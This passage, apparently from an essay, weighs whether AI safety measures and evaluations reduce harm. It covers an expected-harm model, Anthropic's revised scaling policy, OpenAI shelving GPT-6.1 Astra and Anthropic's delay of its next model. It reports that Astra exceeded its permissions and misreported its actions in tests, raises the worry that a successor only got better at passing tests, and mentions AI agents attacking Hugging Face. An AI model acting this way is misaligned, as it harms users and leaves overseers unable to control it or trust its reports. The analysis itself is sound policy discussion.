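They do not object to safety measures in general. Sterilising surgical instruments doesn't make the instruments more dangerous later.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety will improve fast enough, relative to the danger, to prevent the failure. They argue that every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people, and that each step towards perfect reliability is harder than the last, while doing damage takes no precision. Even if safety kept pace with danger on average, a brief lapse could be catastrophic, and a later one would do more damage. They think measures to limit the damage face the same difficulties, and that some would also delay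 the failure until AI was more powerful.

Another reply is that later failures matter too. In an example from the paper, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. If we can save only the village, saving it means that the first successful attack will be on the town and will be worse, but we should obviously still save it. Cappelen and colleagues accept this, but doubt that we can be as certain of later AI disasters as the example requires. They add that preventing small disasters might bring a final one sooner by making AI seem safe and attracting money.

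A small calculation shows how much depends on this point. Suppose failures occur at random, λ times a year, and the harm from each grows at a continuous rate k as AI becomes more powerful. Over T years, the expected harm from the first failure is

λ × (1 − e^(−(λ − k)T))/(λ − k)

and the expected harm from all failures is

λ × (e^(kT) − 1)/k

The table uses a growth rate of 0.25 a year over ten years and counts a failure today as one unit of harm.

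| Failures per year | Expected harm from the first failure | Expected harm from all failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 44.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 22.4 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.45 |

Cappelen and colleagues argue that if only the first failure counts, safety measures that cut the failure rate from one a year to one every ten years increase expected harm. A further cut to one a century makes a failure within ten years unlikely, so expected harm over that period falls well below its level at one failure a year. Each cut reduces expected harm if every failure counts.

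Cappelen and colleagues say that learning from failure doesn't rescue the case for safety, because the same argument applies to each new climb. But a climber who falls starts again from the ground, whereas AI normally keeps its abilities after a failure. Their argument therefore works best if the first serious failure stops AI development or ends civilisation. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* finds it quite plausible that no early disaster will lead to an adequate response. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and OpenAI released a more capable model in September. The attack was far smaller than a disaster with 10,000 deaths, but it suggests that minor failures don't stop AI development.

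The argument becomes stronger if safety measures also speed up the growth of AI's power. Suppose halving the failure rate, from one a year to one every two years, attracted enough investment to double the growth rate of harm from 0.25 to 0.5. The expected harm from all failures would then rise from 44.7 to 147. This is a form of induced deployment in which better safety raises the severity of each failure instead of the amount of use.

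None of this is an argument against using a test to stop a release. A test is like the climber's chalk when passing it gives a developer permission to build something more powerful, but a test that leads a developer to stop is more like telling her to come down. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected to Cappelen and colleagues' paper that the main safety measure people argue for is a pause or a halt. The paper does mention a ban on some AI research as a possible consequence of its argument.

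### Anthropic changes its promise

Under Anthropic's earlier safety policy, passing a test could help the company move on to more powerful models. It had promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, so better safeguards allowed it to continue. The same rule could also force it to stop. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 the policy's most significant update yet.

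Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company still promises to delay highly capable models if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or if all competitors with such models can make a strong case that they have contained the risk of catastrophe. It makes no such promise when careless rivals are close behind, which is probably when the danger is greatest.

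Anthropic makes the argument about rivals given above, that if it paused alone, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This holds only if enough of the use of Anthropic's models would move to sufficiently worse ones. The policy requires Anthropic to analyse its competitors when it relies on this argument. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, Anthropic's board and an oversight trust must approve it, but the policy sets no numerical test. In July 2026, Anthropic still stated in a later version of the policy that the situation had not yet arisen.

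The change was also partly due to a failure of evaluation. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its models came close to thresholds without clearly crossing them. They passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. Anthropic added safeguards anyway, but because it was uncertain about the risk, it had a weak case for asking others to do the same. Better tests might have reduced that uncertainty, but they wouldn't have addressed the other reasons Anthropic gave for the change, which were political resistance to regulation and the difficulty of meeting the strictest security standards alone.

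In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi wrote that Anthropic was basically giving up hard barriers to release, though he preferred that it do so openly rather than quietly break a promise. A LessWrong commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Other companies will find it harder to trust a promise to stop if the company that made it can withdraw it just before it becomes hard to keep.

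The old policy did have some effect. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer can stop a release on its own. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. In tests, the model sometimes went beyond what it had permission to do and didn't accurately report its actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

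This is the strongest case here for using evaluation to stop a release. The test led directly to OpenAI's decision to withhold the model from the public, which it made the day before its annual developer conference, while competing with Anthropic and Google. The decision also meant giving up an improvement, because Jain said the model had become less "lazy" when tasks got difficult. Training it to persist had apparently made it harder to keep within its limits.

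The amount of harm avoided is unknown. Customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra, so that amount depends on how much the two models' failure rates differ in ordinary use, which OpenAI hasn't published. OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders can't easily tell how much it had fixed the faults and how much the new model had only got better at passing the tests.

OpenAI also had more reason than usual to act on the result. An agent that ignores instructions and misreports its work harms paying customers, so the developer bears much of the cost in lost business. The biological catastrophes in Anthropic's policy would mostly hurt people who had never used its models. OpenAI's decision is therefore weaker evidence that a company would stop when the harm falls on people other than its customers. OpenAI did limit access to GPT-6 Astra's cyber functions, where the victims would have been outsiders,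 but it still released the model.

Anthropic has since delayed work unilaterally as well. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would postpone the first stage of training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) instead describes this as a pause in general release. Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work and may extend the delay if they make too little progress.

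The announcement is evidence that a company can choose to delay on its own despite competition, especially since Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where leading American companies are often only a few months apart. But he said that no incident had prompted the decision, so the announcement doesn't show that a bad test result would make Anthropic stop. A six-week delay also sets a company back much less than an indefinite halt would.

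Amodei also called for a law requiring government agencies or licensed outside organisations to test the most advanced models. Regulators could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. A regulator who counted everyone's gains and losses would be much more like the lone decision-maker who can't expect to lose from better information. The regulator could also stop rivals at the same time, but only within its jurisdiction. Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months, so a long delay in the United States alone could still move some use to models that American regulators don't control.
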